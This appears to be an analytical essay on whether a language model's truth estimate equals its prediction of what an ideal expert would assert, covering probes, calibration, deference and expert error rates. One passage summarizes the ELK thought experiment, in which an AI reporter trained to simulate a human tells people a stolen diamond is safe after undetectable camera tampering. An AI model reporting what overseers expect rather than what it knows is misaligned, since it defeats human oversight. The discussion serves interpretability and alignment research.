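# Whether a calibrated model's truth estimate collapses into an idealized expert's credence

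## What the argument says and the terms it uses

A language model is a program that developers train to predict text, one word or piece of a word at a time, from an enormous body of human writing. Along the way it picks up a good deal about the world. Researchers disagree about what that amounts to: whether something inside the model estimates what is true, or whether the model only estimates what a well-informed writer would say. According to the deflationary argument, these two estimates must be the same number if the writer is good enough, so the distinction matters much less than it seems to. (The argument has no connection with the deflationary theory of truth in philosophy.)

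Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that a particular salt dissolves in ethanol, and a perfectly reliable chemist, when asked, says that the salt dissolves if and only if it does. The model should also give a probability of 0.7 to the chemist saying that it dissolves. A probability of 0.6 would require cases where the salt dissolves and the chemist doesn't say so, and there are none. With an ordinary chemist, the two probabilities differ. If the chemist answers correctly nine times in ten, whether or not the salt dissolves, the probability of the chemist saying that it dissolves is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

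### How a text predictor comes to model writers

Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over the next token (a word or fragment of a word) given the tokens so far. Writers are not part of this definition, but knowing who is writing helps a great deal in predicting the next token.

Andreas demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). A third of the encyclopedia's authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author, and nothing in the data identified who it was. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network to predict them. A simple classifier could then identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article.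 When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, it produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

Real training text is messier, but Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe present-day AI assistants in much the same terms. In the first stage of training, the model learns to simulate many personas, meaning characters or types of author, such as real people, fictional people and other AI systems. Later training refines one persona, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. Marks and colleagues are willing to speak of the Assistant's beliefs, as one might speak of the beliefs of a character in a novel, but are more wary of ascribing beliefs to the network that produces it. They are also unsure how complete this account is. Andreas goes further, arguing that if people with incompatible beliefs wrote the training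 text, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition. On this view, only the individual agents that the model simulates have beliefs.

The writer behind an answer need not be one person. In *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, Owain Evans suggests that a model answering immediately, without writing out its reasoning, pools many human answers and gives more weight to those from sources that tend to be truthful. On this account, it gets Fermat's Last Theorem right because reliable texts do, not because it has checked the proof. Evans presents parts of this as speculation, and a model that reasons at length before answering may well be doing something else. But the account allows for a source that no human matches, one better informed than any of the people whose answers went into it.

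### Credence, calibration and the ideal source

A model's credence in a statement p, written P(p), is the probability it assigns to p being true. Researchers often try to find it with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, warn that a probe's probabilities need not be the model's credences, because training corrects the probe's errors without changing the model. They compare this to forecasting share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answer. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are the opposite of what he thinks.

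A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. For instance, the credences in p and not-p must add up to 1. A model is calibrated if, among the statements to which it gives probability x, a fraction x are true. The deflationary argument relies on coherence, and a model can have either property without the other, so a calibrated model may not meet the argument's requirements.

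Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of a hundred chemical claims, of which 70 are true, and 0.5 to each of another hundred, of which 50 are true. It also assigns a probability of 0.6 to the perfectly reliable chemist asserting each of the two hundred claims. The chemist will assert the 120 true claims, which are 60% of the total. The model is therefore calibrated about both the claims and the chemist, even though its two estimates differ for every claim.

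A source is a writer or speaker, real or imagined, whose statements the model predicts. The predicted assertion, written P(A), is the probability the model gives to a source asserting p when asked whether p. An ideal source, when asked, asserts p whenever p is true and never when p is false. A careful scientist who never says anything false but often declines to answer is therefore not an ideal source.

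What experts say is also distinct from how confident they are. An expert's credence is written π(p), and the model may be uncertain what it is. If the expert knows whether the salt dissolves, π(p) is either 1 or 0. A model whose own credence is 0.7 then assigns probability 0.7 to π(p) being 1 and 0.3 to it being 0, rather than predicting that the expert is 70% sure. The average of those possible credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.7, and this is the model's expectation of π(p). The claim that a model's truth estimate collapses into an idealized expert's credence must therefore refer to the model's expectation of that credence.

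Ordinary speakers fall well short of the ideal, and models' predictions seem to reflect this. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) compared the speaker that various models appeared to assume with several candidates, each with different rules about what she may say. A speaker who may say whatever is literally true was the closest match for only one model, and only when it answered without reasoning. Most models probably assume a speaker who may assert only what she believes. Such a speaker can say that a skywalk is unsafe because she believes it is, even against her evidence, and the speakers that the models assumed did the same. If that is right, a model asked to predict a speaker it has no special information about is predicting what the speaker believes, and P(A) for that speaker can differ greatly from P(p).

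### Why anyone asks

Models sometimes output false statements with great confidence, so developers would like to determine what a model represents as true without relying on its output. The usual tool is a truth probe, a classifier trained on the model's activations to separate statements that people have labelled true from those they have labelled false. If the probe also sorts new statements correctly, one might conclude that it has found where the model represents truth.

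The difficulty is with the labels. People can only label statements whose truth they already know, and for those statements truth lines up with a lot of other properties. Levinstein and Herrmann list some of them: acceptance by the scientific community, for example, or belief by some particular person. A probe that tracked either of these would have scored well on the datasets they used. If some of the labels are wrong, a probe that tracks common belief could even beat one that tracks truth. (Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels altogether in their search for a model's own beliefs.)

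The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained on a model from Meta classified scientific statements as true or false with 81 to 83% accuracy. On negated versions of such statements, accuracy fell to 41% or lower, which is worse than chance. So the probes had not found truth. They had not found anyone's opinion either, because a person who accepts that the earth orbits the sun will reject the negation.

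Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, give the best reason to take the source reading seriously. They assume that no writer in the training text is truthful about everything. Truthful writers may still share enough features, such as formality, for a model to group them into one persona. The model could then separate true statements from false ones by inferring whether that persona is speaking. To test this, they trained a probe on the chatbot Alpaca to predict, from the question alone, whether the answer would be truthful. The probe reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of about 65%, which is modest but better than guessing. Alpaca has not yet produced an answer at that stage, so the probe must be picking up something about the question or about the kind of speaker it calls for.

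They also trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to one set of questions, and its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. One would expect this if the training had selected a type of speaker. But Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with what most domain experts accept. Under that definition, truth and expert opinion cannot differ, so these experiments could not have shown which of the two the model represents.

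*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, is the best-known statement of the practical worry. It describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show, and another part, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is going on. The reporter could be a direct translator, which puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video. If the people labelling the training examples make no mistakes, the two kinds of reporter give identical answers throughout training. If the labellers do make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. If someone then takes the diamond and tampers with the camera in a way no human could detect,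 the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

The person in that story is not an ideal source, since they have only the video and the plan of action to go on. If a reporter instead predicted what a fully informed observer would say, it would report the theft too. Much of the deflationary argument's appeal comes from this suggestion that simulating someone may be fine, provided they know enough.

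### The argument in four steps

The version below is a reconstruction. It combines positions that appear separately in the literature, mainly the view that language models work by simulating writers and the proposal that they reach the truth through a truthful persona.

1. Asked whether p, the source asserts p exactly when p is true.
2. The model is certain of this, meaning that it gives it probability 1.
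3. The model's probabilities are coherent.
4. Therefore the model's predicted assertion for this source equals its credence: P(A) = P(p).

The conclusion follows because a coherent model must assign the same probability to two statements if it assigns probability 1 to their being either both true or both false. The argument doesn't require 0.7 to be a good estimate. A badly informed model can meet every condition, and its estimate about the chemist will then be just as inaccurate as its estimate about the salt.

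The argument requires the model to assign probability 1 to the chemist being perfectly reliable; it is not enough that the chemist is in fact reliable. If Joshi and colleagues are right that the training text contains no universally truthful writer, the model has no example of an ideal source and has to construct one from a description. The words "a perfectly reliable chemist" in a prompt might be enough for that, but they might instead lead the model to simulate the kind of chemist people describe as perfectly reliable, who is sometimes mistaken.

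The argument also faces a more basic objection. If Andreas is right that the model as a whole has no belief about any proposition, then there is no P(p) for the predicted assertion to equal. The deflationary argument presupposes that the model has a credence, so someone who holds that models only simulate writers can't use it without further argument. Levinstein and Herrmann take seriously the possibility that models have beliefs, since tracking what is true may help predict text, and they regard the question as largely empirical.

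### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who find the argument convincing may have any of these in mind:

- **Equal numbers.** The model's credence in p equals its predicted assertion of p by an ideal source.
- **One variable.** The same internal quantity does both jobs, so there is no separate representation of truth to look for.
- **No practical importance.** A developer has no reason to care which of the two a probe has found.

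The premises imply only that the numbers are equal, not the claim about variables. A truth variable is an internal quantity that tracks whether a statement is true, regardless of who asserts it, and a source variable is one that tracks whether a particular source would assert it. Two quantities can agree everywhere and still be computed differently. For example, the direct translator and the human simulator agree on every training question but work in entirely different ways.

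There is some evidence that models keep the two variables separate for ordinary sources. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus. After being trained on in-character answers, one model identified itself as the character in 98% of tests. Yet its truth-probe scores for falsehoods the character would have believed rose by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

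Their method also requires statements on which the character and the facts disagree. An ideal source never disagrees with the facts, so the method leaves the claim about variables open for ideal sources. Settling it may take a different kind of experiment.

Whether the difference matters in practice depends on which source a probe has found. If the probe tracks what the scientific community accepts, the equality for ideal sources doesn't help on a question where the community is wrong. But a model could have two separate variables and the difference still might not matter to a developer, as long as the experts are right about everything the developer asks. The worrying cases are those where the model has information that the experts lack, which are also the cases where people are least able to supply correct labels.

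## When the predicted assertion of a source equals the model's credence

### The proof for an ideal source

Let p be the claim that the salt dissolves, and let A be the event that the perfectly reliable chemist, asked whether it does, says so. The chemist could say so when it's true or when it's false, and p could be true whether or not the chemist says so. The laws of probability therefore give:

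P(A) = P(A and p) + P(A and not-p)

P(p) = P(A and p) + P(p and not-A)

The model assigns probability 1 to the chemist asserting p exactly when p is true, so the last term in each line is 0. The rest of each line is the same, so P(A) = P(p).

The same two lines apply when the model is only nearly certain that the chemist's answer will match the facts. Subtracting one from the other gives P(A) − P(p) = P(A and not-p) − P(p and not-A), so the gap can't be larger than the total probability of a mismatch. If the model assigns 99% probability to a match, its two estimates differ by at most 0.01. This helps the deflationary argument a good deal, since a model that learned from fallible writers may never assign probability 1 to any source being right.

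Both probabilities must also come from the same context, because a question can carry information. People are more likely to ask whether a mushroom is poisonous when they have some reason to suspect it, so a transcript containing the question may raise the model's credence that the mushroom is poisonous. The predicted answer inside that transcript may then differ from the model's credence outside it for reasons unrelated to the source.

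### Sources that make mistakes

Suppose now that the chemist sometimes gets things wrong. Write c for the model's credence in p. The hit rate, h, is the probability that the chemist asserts p if p is true, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that the chemist asserts p if p is false. Then:

P(A) = hc + f(1 − c)

With c = 0.7, h = 0.98 and f = 0.01, this gives 0.686 + 0.003 = 0.689. A very good chemist is almost as useful to the argument as a perfect one. Rearranging the formula recovers the credence:

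c = (P(A) − f) / (h − f)

Here that is 0.679 / 0.97 = 0.7. Someone who knew the error rates could work out the model's credence about the salt by asking it only what the chemist would say.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same algebra, which goes back to Rogan and Gladen (1978), to correct the scores that language models produce when they grade answers. In this setting, c is the share of answers that are correct, and P(A) is the share that the grading model marks as correct. In one of the paper's examples, the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Its raw score is too high when the true share is below 75%, too low when it is above, and correct at exactly 75%, where the two kinds of error cancel out.

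Every imperfect source has a crossing point like this, at f / (f + 1 − h). For the very good chemist, a model whose credence in a statement is 1/3 also gives probability 1/3 to the chemist asserting it. So if the two numbers agree for a single statement, a researcher can't conclude that the model treats the source as ideal.

The recovery formula works badly when h and f are close, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes for the grading case. If h = 0.55 and f = 0.45, misjudging P(A) by 0.01 shifts the recovered credence by 0.1. If h = f, the chemist's answers are unrelated to the truth, so the credence can't be recovered from them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes that the grader does better than chance (h > f), but the formula only requires h and f to differ. The uncle who is always wrong about share prices has h = 0 and f = 1,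 and the formula correctly gives c = 1 − P(A).

It is harder to know which error rates to use. Lee and colleagues can use averages over many answers, because they want to estimate an average. For a single credence, h and f must be the error rates that the model expects for that statement. Suppose the chemist's rates are 0.98 and 0.01 on most questions, but the model expects 0.6 and 0.3 for this salt because it is a notorious trick question. If the model's credence is 0.7, its predicted assertion is 0.42 + 0.09 = 0.51. Putting the chemist's usual rates into the formula would then give a credence of about 0.52 instead of 0.7.

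### Experts who are unsure

Most experts have credences of their own, so the omniscient chemist needs replacing with someone whose credence in p is π(p). The model defers to this expert about p if, for every x,

P(p given π(p) = x) = x

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives the example of a weather forecaster. If you defer to her, your probability for rain, given that hers is 60%, is also 60%. Elga points out that this involves trusting both the forecaster's information and the way she forms opinions from it.

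The model usually doesn't know the expert's credence, so it spreads its probability over the possible values. By the law of total probability, its own credence is the sum, over all those values, of P(p given π(p) = x) × P(π(p) = x). Deference allows x to replace the first factor:

P(p) = sum over x of x × P(π(p) = x)

The right-hand side is the model's expectation of π(p). If the expert's credence is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, the model's credence must be 0.7. If the expert is fully informed, π(p) can only be 1 or 0, and the sum reduces to the probability that the expert is certain of p. The equality for the perfectly reliable chemist is therefore a special case of this equation.

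Requiring deference for *every* x is demanding. Elga remarks that if you learn the forecaster is confident it will rain eggplants, you should conclude that she is crazy. Such cases have little effect if they are improbable. If the model gives a total probability of 0.02 to credences it wouldn't follow, P(p) and the expectation can differ by at most 0.02. The condition can fail much more widely if the expert lacks evidence that the model has, or doubts their own judgement.

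*Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (Roussos, 2020) connects deference with calibration. If you know that an expert's 30% forecasts come true 30% of the time, you have a good reason to adopt 30% when the expert forecasts it. This reason depends on the expert's calibration, so even a well-calibrated model could be wrong to defer to a poorly calibrated expert.

The result also doesn't hold in reverse, because a model's credence can equal its expectation of an expert's credence even if the model doesn't defer to that expert. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a case that can be adapted to the salt example. The model's credence that the salt will dissolve is 0.5. The expert's credence is 0.2 if the salt will dissolve and 0.8 if it won't, and the model assigns probability 1 to this. The model's expectation of the expert's credence is therefore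 0.5, the same as its own credence. But if the model learned that the expert's credence was 0.8, its own credence should fall to 0. A researcher testing for deference would therefore need to tell the model the expert's credence and see how the model's own credence changes.

*Whose expected value?*, an essay about choosing between ways of doing good, recommends a version of this result to people, saying that our expectations should match our best guesses about an ideal agent's expectations. A person following that advice would estimate the ideal agent's view first and then adopt it. But the equation doesn't specify which estimate comes first. A model could reach 0.7 by weighing the evidence about the salt, by imagining the expert, or by some mixture of the two.

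### From an expert's credence to an expert's words

The expectation result concerns the expert's credence, whereas predicted assertion is the probability that the expert will assert p. If the expert's credence is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, the model's credence in p is 0.7. If the expert asserts p only when their credence is above 0.8, the model's predicted assertion is 0.5. It would be 0 if the threshold were 0.95, and 1 if the threshold were 0.4. In all three cases, the model's credence in p and the probabilities it assigns to the expert's possible credences are the same.

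A threshold for asserting p might come from a penalty for wrong answers, as in some exams. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scoring rule with a stated threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above t. At t = 0.8, a mistake loses 4 points. An expert with a credence of 0.9 in p can expect 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points from asserting it, so it makes sense to answer, but an expert with a credence of 0.5 can expect to lose 1.5 points. Under the usual marking, mistakes aren't penalized, so even a wild guess is worth making.

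Philosophers disagree about how confident people need to be before they state something flatly. Roussos suggests treating a flat statement as a report of high credence, and most philosophers who write about assertion think it requires knowledge or strong justified belief. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) disagree in *Assertion is Weak*. In one of their examples, Liam thinks it 55% likely that John will bring Indian food to dinner and 25% likely that he will bring Chinese. When asked what John will bring, Liam says that John will bring Indian, which seems normal. In another example, someone says that Claire will win a lottery because she bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets, which gives her a 25% chance.

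A language model learns from what people write, so whether such people do talk like this matters more here than whether they should. A model that knew Liam's credences and deferred to them would have credences of 0.55 for Indian and 0.25 for Chinese, but its predicted assertions would be 1 for Indian and 0 for Chinese.

Models also have a confidence threshold when they answer questions themselves. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured models' confidence on a thousand multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. The cutoff was gradual, since an extra 10 percentage points of confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

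This threshold partly reflects the instructions, which warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them had one, and that it was better to be safe than sorry. But the experiment supports treating confidence and willingness to answer as separate. When Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B to raise or lower its confidence, its abstention rate ranged from 7% to 66.5%. They attributed about two thirds of the effect to changes in confidence and about a quarter to changes in the rule that uses confidence to decide whether to answer.

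The error-rate formula still holds for an expert with a threshold, because the threshold is just one cause of misses and false alarms. For the expert who speaks only when their credence is above 0.8, h is 0.45 / 0.7, or about 0.64, and f is 0.05 / 0.3, or about 0.17. Putting these into the recovery formula gives 0.7, the correct value. But calculating h and f required the probability of each credence the expert might have, and anyone who knew those probabilities could have calculated 0.7 directly.

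The threshold makes no difference in two notable cases. In the first, the source is a fully informed expert, whose credence is always 1 or 0, so any threshold in between gives the same answers. In the second, the source has no fixed threshold and asserts p at random, with a probability equal to its own credence. If the model defers to this source, the source's predicted assertion equals P(p) exactly. Few people talk this way, but a language model that samples its answers can behave much like this.

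### Silence, hedging and unprompted statements

An expert below the threshold may say nothing, so a low predicted probability of assertion doesn't imply a high probability of denial. Suppose a chemist is always right when she answers, but answers only 60% of the time, whether or not the salt dissolves. If the model's credence that the salt dissolves is 0.7, it gives probability 0.42 to her saying that it dissolves, 0.18 to her saying that it doesn't, and 0.4 to silence. Given that she answers, the probability that she says it dissolves is 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.7, which equals the model's credence.

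This works only if her silence is unrelated to the truth. If she answers 80% of the time when the salt dissolves and 40% of the time when it doesn't, the two probabilities become 0.56 and 0.12, and the same calculation gives about 0.82. Kalai and colleagues assume silence is unrelated to the truth in their theoretical model of arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Each question has a fixed probability of getting an answer rather than "I don't know", regardless of which answer is correct. Real writers' silence probably does depend on the truth. For example, a company that tests its own product may publish only the good results.

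Hedging raises similar problems. *Strategic Use of (Un)certainty Expressions* (2021) discusses theories on which each expression has its own probability threshold, such as 0.6 for "I believe" and something higher for "I know". A helpful speaker would use the strongest expression available, so one could infer the speaker's credence from the wording. But people also hedge to be polite. A valuer who is certain that a painting is worthless may tell its owner, "I believe that your painting isn't worth much." The paper also describes an experiment by Holtgraves and Perdew in which people used weaker language for more serious problems, such as a car needing a new transmission rather than a new battery, even when the two were equally likely. The same "I believe" could therefore come from someone who is 60% sure or completely sure. Counting hedged statements as assertions of p also has much the same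 effect as lowering the threshold.

Language models learn mostly from text whose writers weren't answering a question. These writers choose what to mention, and they tend to leave out what is expected. Suppose truthful chemists mention the salt's solubility in ethanol in one document in a thousand if it dissolves, and in one in a hundred if it doesn't, because insolubility would ruin a common procedure. A model with a credence of 0.7 that the salt dissolves should give probability 0.0007 to a document saying that it dissolves and 0.003 to one saying that it doesn't. Even though all the chemists are truthful, the model would be more than four times as likely to produce the claim in which it has less credence.

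For this reason, the definition of an ideal source requires that someone has asked the question. The question's wording also matters. Mandelkern and Dorst observe that asking people what they *think* will happen in an election is a standard way to get them to state flatly who will win. Such a question can therefore produce a flat statement from someone who is far from sure. The answer can also be worded in different ways. "It dissolves" and "it's soluble" both assert p, so the predicted assertion has to include the probabilities of both and of every other wording with the same meaning.

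### What one sample hides

Suppose a developer avoids these problems by prompting the model to write as an ideal source who must answer yes or no. The model's credence that the salt dissolves is 0.7, and so is its predicted assertion. It won't write that it is 70% sure, because an ideal source has no doubts. In 70% of samples it will write that the salt dissolves, and in 30% that it doesn't, so its uncertainty shows only in the variation between samples.

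Kalai and colleagues give real examples of such variation, though none involves an ideal source. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The correct answer is 1, so repeated sampling can reveal a model's uncertainty without ever producing the correct answer.

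A few samples may not reveal the model's uncertainty. If the predicted probability of an assertion is 0.7, three independent samples will all agree 37% of the time. A hundred samples would estimate the probability to within about nine percentage points in most cases. The samples also need to come from separate conversations, because once the simulated chemist has said that the salt dissolves, a coherent model that still regards the chemist as ideal must treat this as settled and will repeat the answer if someone asks again.

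A sampled answer from a simulated ideal source is therefore much less reliable than a real ideal source, which would always be right. If the model's credence of 0.7 that the salt dissolves is well calibrated, there is a 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 chance that the salt dissolves and the sampled answer is that it does, and a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance that it doesn't dissolve and the sampled answer is that it doesn't. The sampled answer is right 58% of the time, whereas always giving the likelier answer would be right 70% of the time.

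A developer could skip the sampling and read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output, but that number may not be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated after its initial training on text and less so after reinforcement learning. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide GPT-4o's logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities) by 4.1 before its probabilities matched its accuracy. With only two possible answers, the same adjustment would turn a probability of 97% into 70%. A simulated expert who gives the same answer in nearly every sample might therefore still reflect a good deal of doubt.

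### Why calibration isn't enough

The example of the two hundred chemical claims showed that a calibrated model's two estimates can disagree. There the predicted assertions were the cruder of the two, but it can also be the other way round. Consider ten statements, six of which are true. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.6 in each of them, but when asked what an ideal source would say, it divides them into two groups:

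| Statements | Number true | Credence in each | Predicted assertion of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five | 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Other five | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The credences are calibrated because 60% of the statements are true. The predicted assertions are also calibrated because 80% of the first five statements and 40% of the others are true. Yet the two estimates differ by 0.2 for every statement.

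The model's two probabilities for a single statement are incoherent, so it would lose money if it took bets at the prices they imply. For a statement in the first five, someone could buy a bet from the model for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the statement is true. They could then sell the model a bet for 80 cents that pays a dollar if the ideal source asserts the statement. The payouts always cancel out, so the model loses 20 cents. For the other five statements, the same trick works in reverse.

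In this example, the model is also more accurate when asked what the ideal source would assert than when asked whether the statements are true. The average squared error, a standard measure of a forecast's accuracy, is 0.20 for the predicted assertions and 0.24 for the credences. A developer who assumed the two questions were interchangeable and asked only about truth would miss information that the model has.

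Ordinary training might not prevent this. Kalai and colleagues explain why training on text tends to make a model calibrated. If the model gave too much total probability to the texts it considers likely, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the error. But their argument is about the total probability of a large collection of texts, which can be right even if the individual probabilities are wrong.

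A language model's probabilities for the next word always add up to 1, so in a narrow sense it is always coherent. The proof also requires the model to treat a yes to "Does the salt dissolve?" and a yes from the ideal chemist as true in exactly the same circumstances. These answers follow different prompts, so their probabilities can differ even though the probabilities after each prompt add up to 1. Training might still teach the model to match them, but if the training text contains no ideal source, no examples would directly penalize a mismatch.

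A stricter kind of calibration would guarantee that the model's credence equals the predicted assertion. It requires both numbers to be calibrated within every group of statements that share the same pair of values. If a group had a credence of 0.6 and a predicted assertion of 0.8, exactly 60% and exactly 80% of its statements would have to be true, which is impossible. The model in the example fails this test because its credence is 0.6 in both groups, while 80% of the statements are true in one and 40% in the other.

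## When the model holds evidence the expert lacks

The expectation result applies when the model would adopt the expert's credence on learning it. If the model has relevant evidence that the expert lacks, it shouldn't adopt her credence, however good a chemist she is. Language models often have such evidence. For example, a model predicting what a chemist wrote in 1990 may have been trained on the next thirty years of chemistry journals.

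### Experts and gurus

Elga considers a weather forecaster whose judgement deserves deference but whose information doesn't. In his example, you have been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives rain a probability of 5%. You shouldn't adopt her 5%, since the seeding makes rain much more likely, but her opinion is still a guide to the weather, so you shouldn't ignore it either. Your credence should be roughly what hers would be if she learned about the seeding.

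Elga calls an adviser whom you treat this way a guru. An adviser whose credence you adopt as it stands is an expert in Elga's sense. With X for the model's extra information, the two conditions are:

Expert: P(p given that the adviser's credences are π) = π(p)

Guru: P(p given that the adviser's credences are π) = π(p given X)

The forecaster can have a credence in rain given cloud seeding even if she thinks nobody is seeding the clouds. Treating her as a guru means adopting this conditional credence.

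The guru formula resembles David Lewis's earlier Principal Principle, which is about objective chance, such as a coin's chance of landing heads. The principle requires anyone who knows that this chance is 0.5 to have a credence of 0.5 in heads, unless they have another source of information about the outcome, such as a crystal ball that shows the coin landing heads. *No Crystal Balls* (Spencer 2019) follows the philosopher Ned Hall in using "crystal ball" for anything in the present that carries information about the undetermined future.

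Hall (1994), in *Correcting the guide to objective chance*, dealt with a subtler case where the extra information is about the chances themselves. On some theories, chances depend on the whole pattern of events, including future ones. In the crudest version, a coin's chance of heads is the proportion of heads among all its tosses. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and then melts it down. If its chance of heads is 0.5, the chance of ten heads is about 0.001. But ten heads would have made the chance of heads 1, so anyone who learns that it is 0.5 can rule out ten heads. Hall's solution was to adopt as one's credence the chance of ten heads given that the chance of heads is 0.5, which is 0.

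Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, also distinguished two reasons to defer to an expert. A database expert has more evidence than you, while an analyst expert is better at judging what evidence supports. Elga's guru is an analyst expert, since you supply the evidence the guru lacks. The chemist who wrote in 1990 may be an excellent analyst expert but is a poor database expert on anything discovered since.

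### A result the expert hasn't seen

Suppose the model and a chemist both start with a credence of 0.5 that a salt dissolves. The model then receives a test result that is nine times as likely if the salt dissolves as if it doesn't. This raises the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, so the model's credence rises to 0.9. The chemist hasn't seen the result and stays at 0.5. If the model has this information about her, its estimate of her credence is 0.5, which differs from its own credence even though both have reasoned perfectly.

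The gap can be even larger for predicted assertion. If the chemist asserts only what she believes to a degree above 0.8, the model's predicted probability that she will assert that the salt dissolved is 0. A researcher who mistook that probability for the model's credence would conclude that the model was certain the salt didn't dissolve.

The model may be unsure whether the chemist has seen the result. Suppose it gives probability q to her having seen it, independent of whether the salt dissolves. Its expectation of her credence is then 0.5 + 0.4q, or 0.7 if q is 0.5. This number depends partly on how well read the model takes her to be. A prompt that describes her as a professor instead of a student could raise it without changing the model's credence about the salt.

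The result doesn't have to be secret, either; thousands of other chemists may know it. The distinction matters whenever the model has more evidence than the writer whose words it is predicting. The claim that it matters only where the model has more evidence than any writer could have is therefore too strong as stated.

Treating the chemist as a guru restores the equality in an amended form. Suppose she has private evidence of her own, from a different test that comes out positive 80% of the time if the salt dissolves and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The model knows that she ran this test but not how it came out. Her credence must be 0.8 or 0.2. If the two tests are independent once it is settled whether the salt dissolves, the numbers are:

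| Her test | Model's probability of this outcome | Her credence | Her credence given the model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.74 | 0.8 | 0.973 |
| Negative | 0.26 | 0.2 | 0.692 |
| Model's expectation | | 0.644 | 0.9 |

The model's expectation of her credence is 0.644, well below its own 0.9. But its expectation of her credence *given the result that the model saw* is exactly 0.9. This expectation equals the model's own credence for any guru, because the derivation of the expectation result still holds when π(p given X) replaces π(p).

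Supplying the missing information takes more care if it concerns the date. Elga describes someone waiting for a train without a watch. They are 50% confident that it will come, and sure that if it does, it will come in exactly an hour. After 55 minutes they can't tell whether the hour has passed, so their confidence drops to perhaps 40%. They can foresee this drop, but it gives them no reason to lower their confidence in advance. Elga's remedy is to use the credence they would have at that point if they knew that exactly 55 minutes had passed. The same problem can arise with a simulated chemist in an undated transcript. To say whether a solvent is still legal, she needs to know the date as well as the history of the law.

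### Giving the expert everything the model knows

A defender of the deflationary argument can respond by giving the imagined expert the test result and the rest of the model's evidence. She started at 0.5, as the model did, and sound reasoning takes her to 0.9, so her credence matches the model's estimate again.

The model's estimate and the expert's credence match because the expert now has the same prior and evidence as the model and combines them by the same rule. They would match whatever the question was and however bad the prior. To predict her credence, the model has to work out what its own evidence supports, which it would have done anyway, so the match gives a researcher no new information about the model.

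The argument therefore faces a dilemma, because the equality can be false if the expert lacks some of the model's evidence, and is trivial if she has exactly the model's evidence and reasons from it in the same way.

The developers of the imaginary AI that guards a diamond could try this repair by asking the human simulator to simulate a person who understands everything the predictor has worked out. The reporter would then have to put the predictor's knowledge into a form a person could understand, which is what the direct translator is meant to do. The repair therefore assumes a solution to the problem the developers were trying to solve.

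The perfectly reliable chemist in the original four-step argument avoids the first half of the dilemma. She already knows whether the salt dissolves, so she could learn nothing more about it from a test result. When the model sees the result, its credence that the salt dissolves and its predicted probability that she will say so both rise to 0.9. This equality need not hold for a more realistic authority, such as a leading specialist or the scientific community.

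Even with the same evidence, the expert and the model can disagree if their priors differ. A chemist who started at 0.2 would have odds of 1:4, and the same test result would take her to 9:4, or about 0.69. Philosophers disagree about whether she and the model could both be rational. Evidential Uniqueness is the thesis that a body of evidence supports only one rational credence in each statement. Some arguments for it start from principles about deference, and *Deference and Uniqueness* proposes one that is more general and more plausible. If the thesis is false, an ideally rational expert could have all the model's evidence and still disagree with the model, so the equality could fail even after the repair.

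### Experts who know more or reason better

The best reply to the dilemma is that it leaves out the most interesting experts, those who have all the model's evidence and some of their own. Suppose the chemist from the table has also seen the model's result. Her credence is now either 0.973 or 0.692, and the model's evidence doesn't settle which. The model's expectation of her credence is 0.9, equal to its own credence, although hers can't be 0.9. This match isn't trivial, because the model's credence would change if it were given hers.

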